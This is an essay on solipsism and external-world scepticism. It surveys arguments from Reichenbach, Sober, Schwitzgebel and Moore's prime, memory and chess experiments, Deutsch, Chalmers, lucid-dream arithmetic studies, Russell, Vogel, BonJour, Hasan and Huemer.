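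A solipsist's experience is full of such gaps, since she looks away, blinks and sleeps. If she says that a high fire is always followed by a low one, she is wrong whenever she leaves the room. She can make the law conditional, so that it describes what she would see if she looked. But then she has to say that she would have seen water over the rock at three this morning, when she was in a dreamless sleep. According to narrow solipsism, nothing existed at that moment, so it is hard to see what made this true. She might say instead that last night's experiences caused this morning's, with nothing in between. Schwitzgebel and Moore find causation across such gaps somewhat uncomfortable, though not impossible.

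Hume was explaining why we believe in lasting objects, and he did not think he had justified the belief. When we believe in them, we assume more regularity in the world than we have ever found in our perceptions, and he did not see how habit alone could lead us to do that. He thought that imagination continues past what we have perceived, like a galley that keeps moving after the rowers have stopped. Later philosophers used his observation about regularity as evidence for the belief.

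### Reichenbach's birds and Sober's beach

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach argued that experience makes the existence of an external world probable. He did not try to prove that there is one. Probability is central to the book, which, according to *Ornithology in a Cubical World* (1999), he regarded as his refutation of logical positivism.

Reichenbach imagines people who live inside a huge cube and cannot get near its sides. Birds outside cast shadows on the translucent ceiling, and a ghost has arranged lights and mirrors so that each bird also casts a shadow on a wall. Whenever a shadow on the ceiling flaps its wings, a shadow on the wall does the same. Reichenbach thinks the inhabitants will eventually infer that something outside the cube causes both shadows, and that we can likewise infer things beyond our experiences from patterns in those experiences.

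The inhabitants might instead conclude that the ceiling shadows cause the wall shadows. When a bird flies higher, its shadow on the wall moves but its shadow on the ceiling doesn't, so the ceiling shadow's position does not fully determine the wall shadow's. But the inhabitants could suppose that some hidden factor accounts for the rest. Reichenbach replies that whenever they have found matching shadows on a screen inside the cube, they have also found a third body responsible for both, so they will expect the same of the ceiling and wall.

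This reply has two weaknesses. Even inside the cube, one spot can cause another, for instance when a mirror reflects light from one screen onto a second. More importantly, the inhabitants have seen both shadows and the bodies that cast them, at least inside the cube. I have never been able to compare my experiences with anything beyond them, so I have no similar observations to rely on.

Elliott Sober recognised the weaknesses in Reichenbach's argument and tried to strengthen it in 2011, using the idea that we learn about causes by intervening. He imagines sitting on a beach, seeing and hearing the waves break. When he closes his eyes, he still hears the waves, and when he blocks his ears, he still sees them. So neither experience causes the other, and they presumably have a common cause. A solipsist could suggest that the cause is Sober's intention to go to the beach, but the sights and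 sounds match more closely than that intention alone would lead us to expect. Sober challenges the solipsist to find a better common cause within experience.

Schwitzgebel, who sympathises with Sober's aim, thinks that a solipsist can meet this challenge. The common cause could be my first experience of the beach, which produces all the later ones, or each experience could cause the next in a chain. If I close my eyes, the sound of the waves keeps the chain going until I open them again. If I also block my ears, my belief that I will soon see and hear waves has to keep it going. Sober's example does not rule this out, but the reply has the disadvantage of giving a vague belief the power to produce detailed experiences of waves.

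Quantum physics provides another reason not to rely too heavily on the principle that matching events must have a common cause. The physicist David Mermin described a device with two separate detectors, each with three settings and a light that flashes red or green. When the settings are the same, the colours always match. The natural explanation is that the particles carry matching instructions from their common source, with one colour for each setting. With only two colours for three settings, at least two settings must share a colour. The colours should therefore match at least a third of the time when the settings differ, but quantum theory predicts that they match only a quarter of the time. Unless something unusual connects the detectors or the choice of settings, no ordinary common cause can explain this. The sights and sounds at the beach may still have a common cause, but a solipsist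 who denies that they do is not breaking a universal rule of reasoning.

### Is a good model enough?

An instrumentalist would say that I don't need to look for a cause, because a good model of my experiences is enough to predict them. My model of the coast includes a sea that rises and falls, and it has predicted my experiences well. If I say that the sea is real, I can usefully mean only that my best model includes it. If a better model left the sea out, I would switch to that one. Whether there is also a sea outside every model makes no difference to what I should expect to see.

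Like Christine Ladd-Franklin, the instrumentalist doesn't say that only experience exists. The instrumentalist also avoids some apparently endless disputes, such as whether there are universes that could never affect anyone's experience.

Realists answer that she has left the model's success unexplained. Sometimes a model correctly predicts observations quite unlike those that inspired it. For example, Paul Dirac's equation for the electron led him to predict a new particle, the positron, in 1931, and Carl Anderson found it the following year. If a student gets 95% on a difficult exam, we do not think she guessed. Realists think our models likewise succeed because they are at least partly right about something.

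The comparison with guessing is a little unfair, since the instrumentalist agrees that experience has patterns and that we have found some of them. She can add that we keep the models that work and discard the rest, so we should expect our current models to have worked. But this explains only their past success, not why a model that predicted yesterday's tides also predicts tomorrow's, or why Dirac's equation fitted a particle nobody had yet observed.

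The instrumentalist can fairly reply that realists have to stop explaining somewhere too. A realist explains my experience of the rock by the tide, and the tide by the gravity of the moon and the sun, but eventually she reaches laws she cannot explain. Saying only that "external reality" is responsible doesn't help either, because that would fit any experience. To explain why high tide comes every twelve hours and twenty-five minutes, she has to describe the moon's motion and the earth's rotation.

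Still, the realist at least has an explanation. Schwitzgebel and Moore consider leaving a regularity unexplained, but they reject this as contrary to the spirit of science when an explanation is readily available. That seems right as a working rule, although it does not settle whether the explanation justifies the extra things it assumes. A realist believes in a moon, an ocean and many other things that a solipsist does without, so she needs to show that her account is simpler in some way that matters. Even if she succeeds, whatever keeps the tide regular while I am asleep might be an unconscious part of me.

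## Could my own mind be producing everything without my knowing it?

A narrow solipsist denies that anything lies behind experience, so I need a reason to think something does before I ask whether an unconscious part of me produces mine. Schwitzgebel and Moore looked for such a reason by experiment. They looked for signs of abilities that a person's conscious mind lacks, because another regularity like the rhythm of the tide would not have provided that reason.

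### Three contests

Schwitzgebel was the only subject. He did all three experiments in one day because he would not assume he had existed the day before.

The first experiment used what seemed to be a spreadsheet that could recognise prime numbers. It produced twenty arbitrary numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out any divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the 800 such numbers, 382 are prime, so someone guessing at random would be right about half the time. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each number was prime, then looked at the spreadsheet's answer, and finally worked out the correct answer by hand. He was right about 11 of the 20, and the spreadsheet was right about 19. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, he scored 13 and the spreadsheet again scored 19. He later found that both of the spreadsheet's apparent mistakes were his own, one in long division and one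 in converting a Roman numeral.

The second experiment tested his memory. His seeming graduate student Alan read him twenty three-digit numbers, twice. He could recall only 7, though he recognised 14 in a longer list. He then did the same with twenty groups of three letters, after a two-minute delay, and recalled 8. Alan then showed him what were supposedly the original lists. If nothing exists except conscious experience, nothing could have preserved the items he had forgotten, so the lists he saw should have matched the originals only where he remembered them.

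Schwitzgebel couldn't compare the new lists with items he had forgotten. But Alan had made the lists using simple rules, which he revealed only afterwards. The numbers were the decimal digits of 1/2012 without the initial zeros, which begin 497, 017, 892. The letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which begin IAE, DEM. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that the new lists followed these rules throughout, and the lists included everything he had recalled. He estimated that even with a billion possible simple rules, the chance that one would fit seven remembered items by luck was about one in a million. So the original lists, including the parts he had forgotten, had almost certainly followed the same rules.

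In the third experiment, he played twenty games of speed chess against Alan, with about five seconds for each move. He lost 17, won 2 and drew 1. He wondered whether he had secretly wanted to lose, since losing would support the conclusion he hoped for. But he was aware only of trying to win, and an unconscious wish to lose would itself have been outside his stream of experience.

The chess argument only works for the loser. In a footnote, Moore agrees that he himself exists but is not sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. Within the experiment, Moore appears to be "some sort of chess-playing god", so he can't use his own defeat as evidence against solipsism.

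### A law about primes

A narrow solipsist could accept all these results and attribute them to laws of experience. For the first experiment, she needs a law that makes "prime" appear beside 1867 and "nonprime" beside 1387, which is 19 times 73. But 1867 looks at least as much like 1387 as like 3023, which is prime, and it looks nothing like MMCCCXXXIII, which is also prime. The primes share a property of the numbers that the symbols stand for, and Schwitzgebel was not aware of which numbers had it when the answers appeared. The law would therefore have to depend on something that was neither visible in the numerals nor present anywhere else in his consciousness.

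The tide is much easier for her to explain, because its rhythm connects times and sights she has experienced. The spreadsheet's answers depend on a calculation, and if narrow solipsism is true, nobody had done that calculation when the answers appeared.

She might reply that ordinary psychology also has odd laws about meaning. For example, an advertisement can remind me of something only loosely related to it without my noticing the connection. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that in such cases we assume that something mundane, such as the firing of neurons, makes the connection, but the narrow solipsist has no neurons to appeal to.

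She could also explain the memory test by saying that Schwitzgebel invented the rules when Alan seemed to announce them, and that this invention retroactively determined what he had heard. He calls this a desperate move, at least for someone who wants to apply normal scientific standards. She would also need another law to explain the chess, whereas a real Alan would explain both the chess and the lists.

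None of this proves that narrow solipsism is false. Fundamental laws may be strange, and Schwitzgebel, who had to make the solipsist's predictions for her, admits that it is hard to say what she should expect to experience. Still, she has to keep adding laws she had no reason to expect, and he seems right to count this against her view.

Stanisław Lem had already described a similar test in his novel *Solaris* (1961), though Schwitzgebel and Moore discovered this only later. The hero, Kelvin, fears he has gone mad. In the passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Proof that the external world exists* (2014), he asks a satellite which galactic meridians it is crossing at 22-second intervals, to five decimal places. When the answer arrives ten minutes later, he hides it in a drawer unread and spends an hour or more calculating the figures himself. He reasons that if his deranged mind had invented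 the satellite's figures, they could not match his own.

Kelvin is trying to show more than Schwitzgebel was. He wants to rule out that a hidden part of his own mind produced the figures, so he has to assume that no such part could do the calculation in ten minutes. Schwitzgebel didn't need this assumption, because a hidden part of his mind that could do the calculation would already refute narrow solipsism.

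### The self-deceiving subject

Schwitzgebel and Moore concede that the source of these results could be something material or divine, an evil demon, an "ectoplasmic computer" or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel himself, as long as it can host intelligence. The experiments therefore do not count against wide solipsism. When Schwitzgebel and Moore reported the chess games on a blog in 2012, the first commenter suggested that the opponent might be Schwitzgebel's unconscious mind, and Schwitzgebel agreed that the results allowed this.

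The idea that a hidden part of me arranges my experience is not new. According to US Represented's *Joseph Campbell on Schopenhauer, Will, and Life's Composition* (2022), the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer observed that a person who looks back over a long life may find that it had a plot, in which apparent accidents were indispensable. He suggested that the will within me composes my whole life, just as a part of me that I am unaware of composes my dreams. The Buddhist idealist Vasubandhu believed in a store consciousness that shapes experience without our awareness. Neither concluded that only his own mind existed.

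A self-deceiving subject is a mind whose unconscious part produces all its experience and hides this from its conscious part. To produce experiences like mine, the unconscious part would need at least the following:

- a model of a world, detailed enough that my kitchen looks right from every angle and the tide comes in on time;
- a store of things I have forgotten or never noticed, such as the rest of Alan's lists;
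- skills I lack, so that it can recognise primes at once, beat me at chess and produce conversations in languages I don't speak;
- a barrier that keeps the model, the store and the skills out of my consciousness, even when I try as hard as I can to use them.

Strangely, the barrier would mean that during the chess games, one part of Schwitzgebel knew how to win while the rest of him struggled to find a decent move.

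A reader of the blog post replied that he could surprise himself at chess. He sometimes plays both sides, turning the board after each move. In one game, Black was winning and busy chasing White's pieces. White used threats against Black's queen to hide the advance of a bishop and a knight, and Black noticed the danger too late. The reader insisted that he had not let White win.

Schwitzgebel answered that both plans were probably available to introspection, even if the player set one aside while he thought about the other. If the winning plan had not been available, it would have belonged to a non-conscious part of him, and narrow solipsism would be false anyway. A plan might also be conscious but too peripheral to notice. But Schwitzgebel can notice the hum of a refrigerator by shifting his attention to it, and no such shift would have revealed Alan's strategy. He found the suggestion interesting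 but a bit strained.

### Deutsch's argument

The natural objection to the idea of a self-deceiving subject is that it is too convoluted to believe. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch tries to explain what is wrong with it. He imagines a professor who lectures in defence of solipsism and then has to say whom he was trying to persuade. The professor might answer that his students are dream-people, and that their objections help him clarify his own ideas.

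Deutsch then asks what the professor means by "myself". If he means only the conscious entity that has the thoughts he is aware of, the dream-people are not part of himself, so he is not alone. If he includes his unconscious mind, most of "himself" is independent of his conscious self. That independent part contains far more than the conscious part, including dream-people who reject solipsism, and it obeys the laws printed in the dream-textbooks on physics. The professor can't object to studying it scientifically, because by his own definition such study is a kind of introspection, which he thinks gives him knowledge.

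Deutsch concludes that solipsism is "just realism disguised and weighed down by additional unnecessary assumptions". The solipsist needs everything a realist uses to explain experience, but renames it as part of her mind. She then has to add some inexplicable process that gives her the illusion of living in an external world.

He compares this to a theory he attributes to the Inquisition, which forced Galileo to deny that the earth moves. On this theory, the earth is at rest and the planets travel along complicated paths that make them look exactly as they would if they and the earth orbited the sun. The theory matches every observation made from the earth, but its only explanation of why a planet went backwards across the sky last month is that this is how it would look if the earth did orbit the sun. So nobody can use it to explain anything without first understanding the sun-centred theory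 it contradicts.

The hypothesis that I am deceiving myself has the same defect. If I ask why my hidden mind showed me a dry rock at noon, the best available answer is that the water would have been low at noon if there had been a sea and a moon. All the details of that explanation come from the supposedly false account.

Deutsch accepts that something can look complicated without being real. A person's reflection is as detailed as the person, but we know that nobody stands behind the mirror because a simple account of how mirrors work shows that the detail comes from our side of the glass. Similarly, he argues that if I see monsters attacking me and then wake up, it would be irrational to believe in the monsters when my own mind explains them well enough. So he accepts that an unconscious part of me can explain some experiences, but he argues that it doesn't explain much if its complexity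 needs explaining as much as the world's does.

If the hidden part of me contains little more than my conscious mind does, it can't explain why the spreadsheet was right about the primes or how the forgotten items came back. If it contains enough to explain these things, it has a great deal of structure that exists whether or not I am aware of it, and so is independent of my consciousness. Either way, I can't explain my experience while denying, as the solipsist does, that anything exists beyond my consciousness.

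The dilemma is a good argument for the middle grade of independence, but a wide solipsist already accepts that grade. She disagrees with Deutsch's claim that her view is only realism under another name, and she has a reasonable case. When I hear a scream from the next room at the dentist's, somebody is probably in pain if the people I meet are separate from me, but nobody is if they are parts of my mind with no experiences of their own. The two views therefore differ about what exists, even if the scream sounds the same to me.

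She can also deny that she has added a mysterious process. Most realists think that an unconscious part of me produces my experience of the rock, because I know nothing of the processing that turns light into a seen rock, so both sides believe in a hidden producer. The barrier may need no special machinery either, since I am unaware of what my liver is doing and nothing has to conceal it from me. She does need a source for the detail that a realist thinks arrives with the light. Perhaps a model of the sea is simpler to assume than a sea, though that depends on how we measure simplicity and how much the model has to contain.

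### How much would the hidden part have to contain?

Deutsch writes as though the hidden part would have to include a whole universe, but Chalmers, in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), describes a simulation that includes much less. In what he calls an extendible local matrix, a computer simulates only my surroundings, such as a room of a house in Tucson, and extends them when I walk into another room or fly to another city. It keeps a database of what it has already settled so that new details will fit my memories. It could also leave out atoms and simulate only large objects such as tables and books, with special provisions for microscopic measurements.

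Chalmers applies the same reasoning to the hypothesis that I have always been dreaming. In that case, part of my own cognitive system plays the role of Descartes's demon, and it may model all of space and time or only my local environment. A self-deceiving subject could therefore model much less than a whole universe. For example, it wouldn't need to model the far side of the moon until I seemed to see a photograph of it.

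But the savings are limited. Chalmers points out that a just-in-time simulation costs less to start but takes more work and creativity to continue. Each invented detail must agree with everything already settled, and the list of settled details keeps growing. Some details can't be invented at all. Suppose I choose a long number and ask a seeming computer for its prime factors. I may be unable to find them myself, yet I can check the answer by multiplication. To get it right reliably, the hidden part has to do the calculation or already know the result. (If it had chosen the number, it could have cheated by starting with the factors.)

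So Deutsch overstates how rich the hidden part must be. It only has to be as rich as whatever I manage to check, which may be much less than a world. This weakens his claim that solipsism contains the whole of realism. But it doesn't support denying that something exists beyond my consciousness, because even a simulator that computes only what I check needs a database and the ability to calculate, and I am aware of neither.

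Chalmers also thinks that if a part of me models my kitchen in the right way, then the kitchen I perceive really exists and is made of my own cognitive processes. I would be wrong about what it is made of, and perhaps about what lies far from home, but right that there is a table in front of me. That makes "self-deceiving" an awkward description of my mind. Many philosophers would rather call such a table an illusion. Even on Chalmers's view, the table would depend on a mind, so it would not be independent in the strongest sense.

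### Would it be my mind?

In the comments on the chess experiment, Schwitzgebel suggests that once I have established that some mind is defeating me, I can next ask whether that mind is mine, but then I need a plausible account of what makes a mind mine.

A forgotten name is clearly mine, because I learned it consciously and can often get it back. But I was never aware of the hidden chess player's skill, I can't call on it when I need it, and the player opposes what I am trying to do. A wide solipsist can't say that the player belongs to me because we share a brain, since on her view brains are just part of what the hidden part makes me experience. Producing my experience isn't enough to make it mine either, because Descartes's demon would produce his experience, and nobody thinks the demon is part of Descartes.

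Wide solipsism may therefore be hard to distinguish from the hypothesis that another mind is deceiving me. The more knowledge and independence the solipsist gives the hidden part of my mind to explain my experience, the less reason she has to call it part of me. This doesn't establish that there are rocks on Mars, because it supports at most the existence of another mind. But wide solipsism seems modest mainly because it adds nothing to the one mind I am sure of, and a hidden part with so much knowledge and independence is a considerable addition.

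### What minds do hide from themselves

The self-deceiving subject would seem less far-fetched if minds often produced experiences without recognising them as their own. Dreams are the obvious example. Freud (1900) remarks in *The Interpretation of Dreams* that our own mental activity produces a dream, yet the dream seems so alien that we would as readily say "A dream came to me" as "I dreamed".

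Some hallucinations are similar. People who lose much of their sight sometimes see detailed faces or figures in elaborate costumes, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. They don't choose what they see and are often surprised by it, though they usually realise it isn't real.

In confabulation, people sincerely give false explanations of their actions. The psychologists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man after surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Part of him had chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the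 part that answered didn't know this and made up another reason.

These cases are good evidence that a mind can produce experiences and actions without knowing how, if we accept other people's reports. They are much weaker evidence that a mind can produce a detailed world that stays consistent for decades. The shovel story satisfied the man, but the experimenters could easily see that it was wrong. Schwitzgebel says when he dreams of chess, the moves are vague or unrealistic. He might also dream that he had proved a famous theorem, but he would not wake up with the proof.

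One reader of the blog post objected to this use of dreams. If I have always been dreaming, then I have never been awake and can't say how dreams differ from waking life. Schwitzgebel admitted that the reader might be right, but said he was trying to answer only a simpler solipsistic doubt. But even a lifelong dreamer can notice that she has two kinds of experience, one in which she finds nothing odd about a new whole number between 5 and 6, and another in which spreadsheets correctly identify primes. If the same hidden part of her mind produces both, it is remarkable that it handles arithmetic so much better in one than in the other.

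### Arithmetic in dreams

Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can test the abilities of whatever produces their dreams by questioning the people they meet in them. Tholey (1989), in *Consciousness and Abilities of Dream Characters Observed During Lucid Dreaming*, asked nine experienced lucid dreamers to set tasks for their dream characters, and collected reports of 92 lucid dreams. He counted a task as possible if at least three of the dreamers reported that a character had done it.

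By this standard, dream characters could draw or write from their own point of view, find rhymes, make up verses and name words that the dreamer didn't know. One character told a dreamer that the word "Orlog" described their relationship. He didn't recognise the word, but after waking he found in a dictionary that it was Dutch and roughly meant "quarrel". Tholey adds that some characters correctly told dreamers things about their own past that they had forgotten. If so, the part of the mind that produces dreams can use memories that the conscious part can't recall. The dreamer may likewise have come across "Orlog" once and forgotten it.

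The dream characters were bad at arithmetic. In Tholey's earlier work, none of sixty characters could solve a problem whose answer was greater than twenty. Some later managed five times five or six times six, but in each case the dreamer had known the answer first. An air stewardess said eleven times eleven was 141. A boy said three times four was eleven, and defended his answer by saying he had worked out seven plus four instead.

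Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt then studied arithmetic on its own in *Lucid Dream Mathematics* (2011). They recruited twelve lucid dreamers, nine men and three women, through a German website. One group was to ask a dream character to solve 3 + 4 and 18 − 6, and the other 4 × 2 and 15 ÷ 3. If the answers made sense, the dreamers could go on to harder problems. They sent in 18 reports containing 47 usable problems.

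| Problem | Times asked | Right | Partly right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Subtraction | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Division | 12 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Square root | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 13 | 5 | 20 | 9 |

"Partly right" mostly means that a character gave a wrong answer and then corrected it. Dreamers asked for 3 + 4 five times, and a character got it right once. Twice a character ran away when asked to calculate. Another refused to work out 18 − 6 and agreed with the dreamer's suggestion that the results of sums are private.

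The study gives only weak support to the conclusion that my unconscious mind could not have been the spreadsheet. A mind that struggles with 3 + 4 is unlikely to recognise four-digit primes at a glance, but the sample was small and nobody supervised the dreamers, who had to remember the problems in their sleep and report the answers after waking. They had managed to ask both of the initial questions in only ten of the eighteen reports. The researchers also did not assign the two kinds of problem at random, so the better results for multiplication and division may reflect differences between the dreamers.

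The dreamers were also sometimes no better at arithmetic than their characters. One was convinced throughout her dream that 8 + 2 made 12. Another thought that 15 ÷ 3 was 3, while his dream brother correctly said 5. So dreaming may interfere with calculation in general. If so, we can learn little from these mistakes about what the unconscious mind can do in better conditions.

A solipsist has further reasons not to accept the results as evidence about her limits. She does not believe the twelve dreamers exist as separate people, though she could repeat the experiment in her own dreams. Even if the characters in her dreams failed, she would learn only how well her hidden part calculates in dreams. On her view, that part also produced the spreadsheet's answers, so she already has evidence that it can recognise primes when she is awake. I can't reply that the spreadsheet was outside her mind,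 because that is what we are arguing about.

She still has to explain why her hidden part calculates so badly in dreams and so well when she is awake and seems to be using a computer. A realist can easily explain the difference by saying she really is using one. She can reply that the hidden part works in two ways, but she had no reason to expect this before she saw the results. If waking life were just a longer dream, I would expect its sums to go wrong more often.

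## Is a real world the simpler explanation?

Realists usually answer the underdetermination argument with an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim and Harry, who had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone has just seen them jogging together, and you would probably conclude that they are friends again. That conclusion does not follow logically, and you have no statistics on how often people jog with their enemies, but nothing else you can think of explains the jogging so well.

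A realist can therefore admit that a demon could give me exactly the experience I have now, but deny that the demon explains it as well as the ordinary world does. In *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, Jonathan Vogel (2019) imagines identical twins, Rex and Homer, who look exactly the same to me. If I see Homer, I can't know just by looking that he isn't Rex, but I could know it if I had other information, such as that Rex is abroad. The sceptic thinks a computer could cause my experience in Homer's place as easily as Rex could. The realist therefore needs some further reason to reject the computer, and she looks for it in how well each hypothesis explains my experience.

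Some philosophers think I may reject any hypothesis of total deception simply because it is one. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, objects with an example from art history. Scholars disagree about whether Jan van Eyck painted the Ghent Altarpiece alone or with his brother Hubert. Suppose the evidence slightly favours Jan alone. Someone looking at the altarpiece might also wonder whether he is a brain in a vat. If he needs a special rule to reject the vat hypothesis, it must explain his experience as well as the one-painter hypothesis does, and so better than the two-painter hypothesis. He would then have more reason to think he is a brain in a vat than that Hubert helped. Vogel finds this implausible. It makes more sense to look in the vat hypothesis for the faults we find in other bad explanations.

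### Russell's cat

In *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell grants that my whole life could logically be a dream. He rejects the idea because he thinks real objects explain my experience more simply.

Russell first sets aside a circular argument for an external world. When ten people sit round a dinner table, it seems preposterous to deny that they all see the same tablecloth. Each has slightly different experiences, so, according to the argument, the cloth they share must be something more than those experiences. This assumes the external world it is meant to prove, because I know about the other nine people only through my own experiences.

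Russell's next example is a cat that appears in one corner of the room and later in another. I naturally suppose that it walked across while I wasn't looking. But if the cat consists only of the colours and sounds I experience, it didn't exist while I wasn't looking, and it must have sprung into existence in the second corner. The cat also gets hungry between meals, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow as fast while it doesn't exist as while it does. Such a cat could not be hungry at all, because the only hunger I experience is my own. Patches of colour, Russell writes, are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football". He thinks it is even harder to believe that no thought lies behind the words when other people speak.

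The football remark is a little unfair to the solipsist, who believes that nothing is hungry and that cat-shaped patches tend to approach bowl-shaped ones in the evening. The example is strong because the cat's behaviour at six o'clock depends on how long it has gone without food, including the hours when I was out. Like Hume's example of the porter, it involves a process that continues while I am not observing it.

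Schwitzgebel has two objections to this argument. First, realism does not look simpler, because it requires a universe many light-years wide with billions of things in it, while a solipsist believes only in her own experience. She may have to leave some coincidences unexplained, such as the cat's regular appetite, but her world is so small that it may contain fewer of them in total than the realist's.

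His second complaint is that a cat in a dream can also be hungry when it reappears, though it did not exist in the meantime, and nobody thinks we need a real cat to explain this. Russell replies that waking life more or less suggests our dreams, and that science can more or less explain them if there is a physical world. A banging door, for instance, might make someone dream of a naval battle. Schwitzgebel thinks a solipsist can give a similar reply. If solipsism is true, she can explain the cats and people of waking life as imperfect projections of herself. Her theory lacks detail, but the science of what we dream about does too.

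The second complaint succeeds if the only evidence is that the cat comes back hungry. It is less convincing if I record the cat's meals and can predict when it will be hungry to within half an hour, since few dreams would pass such a test. Russell himself called the argument "less strong than we could wish". He thought we believe in an external world by instinct before we reason about it, that this belief simplifies our account of experience, and that we have no good reason to give it up.

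### Simple in what sense?

Russell and Schwitzgebel disagree partly because "simple" has several meanings. A grain of salt contains an enormous number of atoms, but almost all are sodium or chlorine, and a sentence or two can describe their repeating pattern. A kitchen drawer might contain only fifty things, but if they are all different, it contains more kinds of thing than the salt, and an accurate description would fill several pages.

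If a simpler hypothesis is one with fewer things, Schwitzgebel is right that narrow solipsism is simpler. A realist believes in my experiences too, and adds the cat, the room and the stars. Narrow solipsism also does well if we count kinds of thing, because it posits only experience. Realists who think that mind and matter are different need at least two basic kinds. Those who think that experience is a physical process need only one, so they can claim that their view is as simple as solipsism on this count.

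But a theory's simplicity depends on more than how many things it posits. Ali Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, also counts processes and laws, both how many there are and how many kinds. He adds that we can make any theory simpler by letting it explain less, so we want a theory that explains more with less. By that standard, a solipsist who posits few things but needs a separate law for every pattern in her experience may not have the simpler theory.

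### Replacing a sphere

A deceiver hypothesis is harder to argue against than Russell's dream because a sceptic can copy the realist's explanation piece by piece. In Vogel's example, the deceiver is a computer, and where the realist says that wind moves a sheet of paper, the sceptic says that a wind file activates a paper-motion file. The two accounts have the same structure, so Vogel concedes that neither is simpler in that respect.

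He thinks they differ because of what the pieces are. If something is spherical, its shape explains why it acts like a sphere, such as why it rolls and looks round from every side. A computer file is not spherical, so the sceptic needs a longer explanation of why it makes me experience something that acts like a sphere.

J. Adam Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, quotes the most detailed version of Vogel's argument, about a hyacinth beside a door. The real hyacinth has a location, and Vogel thinks that two physical objects necessarily cannot be in the same place at the same time. The computer file that replaces it in the sceptic's scenario has only a "pseudo-location", such as a set of coordinates. Two files can contain the same coordinates, so the sceptic has to add a rule against it. The realist doesn't need this rule, so her theory is simpler by one law.

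Carter objects that the realist may need a law as well. Part of the reason two objects can't occupy the same place at once is Pauli's exclusion principle, which applies to electrons but not to every kind of particle, and physicists had to discover it by experiment. Vogel gives a better example, the geometrical rule that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going by way of a third. Distances have to obey this rule, but the numbers that represent them in a computer don't have to.

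Hasan has an answer to this too. Suppose a demon imagines a whole world laid out in space, and his thoughts cause my experiences. If he imagines space correctly, he has to imagine distances that obey the rule. The demon hypothesis then needs no extra assumption to explain the geometry, just as realism doesn't, so Vogel's argument may work against the computer hypothesis but not against this one.

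### Matchboxes and windows

Laurence BonJour used a similar contrast in 2003. As Hasan explains, BonJour calls an explanation "analog" if it explains experience by the features of the objects it mentions. For example, my experience of turning a matchbox over has its pattern because something box-shaped is turning. A "digital" explanation combines a representation of a world of such objects with an agent or machine that gives me the experiences I would have if I lived in that world.

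The digital explanation works only if a real matchbox would have explained my experience and the machine imitates the matchbox successfully. The analog explanation needs only the first condition, so it has fewer ways to fail. BonJour offers this point tentatively because an all-powerful God could not fail to imitate a matchbox, so the second condition would add no risk if God were doing the imitating.

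Hasan tries to improve on both arguments by asking what exactly a world of objects in space explains. He begins with a technique that the artist Leon Battista Alberti described in 1436. An artist looks at a scene through a pane of glass with one eye, and traces on the glass the outlines she sees. Geometry determines where each line goes. If the pane is a distance *d* from her eye, and a point in the scene is *x* to the side, *y* up and *z* straight ahead, the point appears on the pane at

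(*dx*/*z*, *dy*/*z*)

The artist can't tell from one drawing what is in front of her. Three lines that meet at a point might be the corner of a box or three separate sticks that happen to line up. If she moves her head a little, the edges of a corner still meet, but separate sticks no longer line up. As she sees the objects from more positions, she can rule out more arrangements of them.

The same rule explains very different experiences. Suppose I look out of a train window half a metre from my eye while the train travels at 20 metres per second. A bush 10 metres away appears to cross the glass at one metre per second, and a barn a kilometre away at one centimetre per second. The rule also implies that a round plate looks elliptical from most positions, and that a ball looks smaller as it rolls away.

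Hasan thinks that a computer would need separate connections between files to produce the bush's movement, the barn's movement and the plate's shape. He seems to conclude this too quickly, because video game software uses a single formula for all such effects. But a game does this by representing a space with objects in it, which makes it a digital explanation in BonJour's sense. Hasan argues that such explanations always contain something extra. The demon needs an idea of every object that the realist uses to explain my experience, and a lasting intention to deceive me.

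A sceptic might drop the intention and suppose that the demon's ideas simply cause my experiences. Hasan answers that this doesn't explain why I experience only medium-sized things near one particular place, when the demon imagines a whole world, including atoms and distant galaxies. A realist can explain it by saying that only some things can affect my eyes. This is a good reply, but the sceptic can explain the same limit with a fairly small addition, such as a rule that the demon's ideas affect me only through the eyes of one imagined body. Hasan's argument is therefore strong against a sceptic who relies on many separate rules, but it favours realism less strongly over a demon with a complete world in mind.

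### What would a brain in a vat experience?

Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, raises a different objection, that a deceiver could produce any experiences at all. He programmed a computer to make 200 pictures, each from a million randomly coloured dots, and they all looked like the static on an untuned television. Almost every possible sequence of experiences would be just as meaningless. So if I know only that a machine is stimulating a brain, and I treat every sequence as equally likely, I should expect the experiences to be meaningless.

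A sceptic will say that the scientists who run the machine don't choose at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider their possible purposes, but he thinks few of these would lead to a life like mine. They might want to give the brain constant pleasure, or the sensation of purple, or something funny to watch. Even if they wanted to simulate an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century, they would need nearly perfect equipment and software with no noticeable bugs. He doesn't estimate how unlikely all this is.

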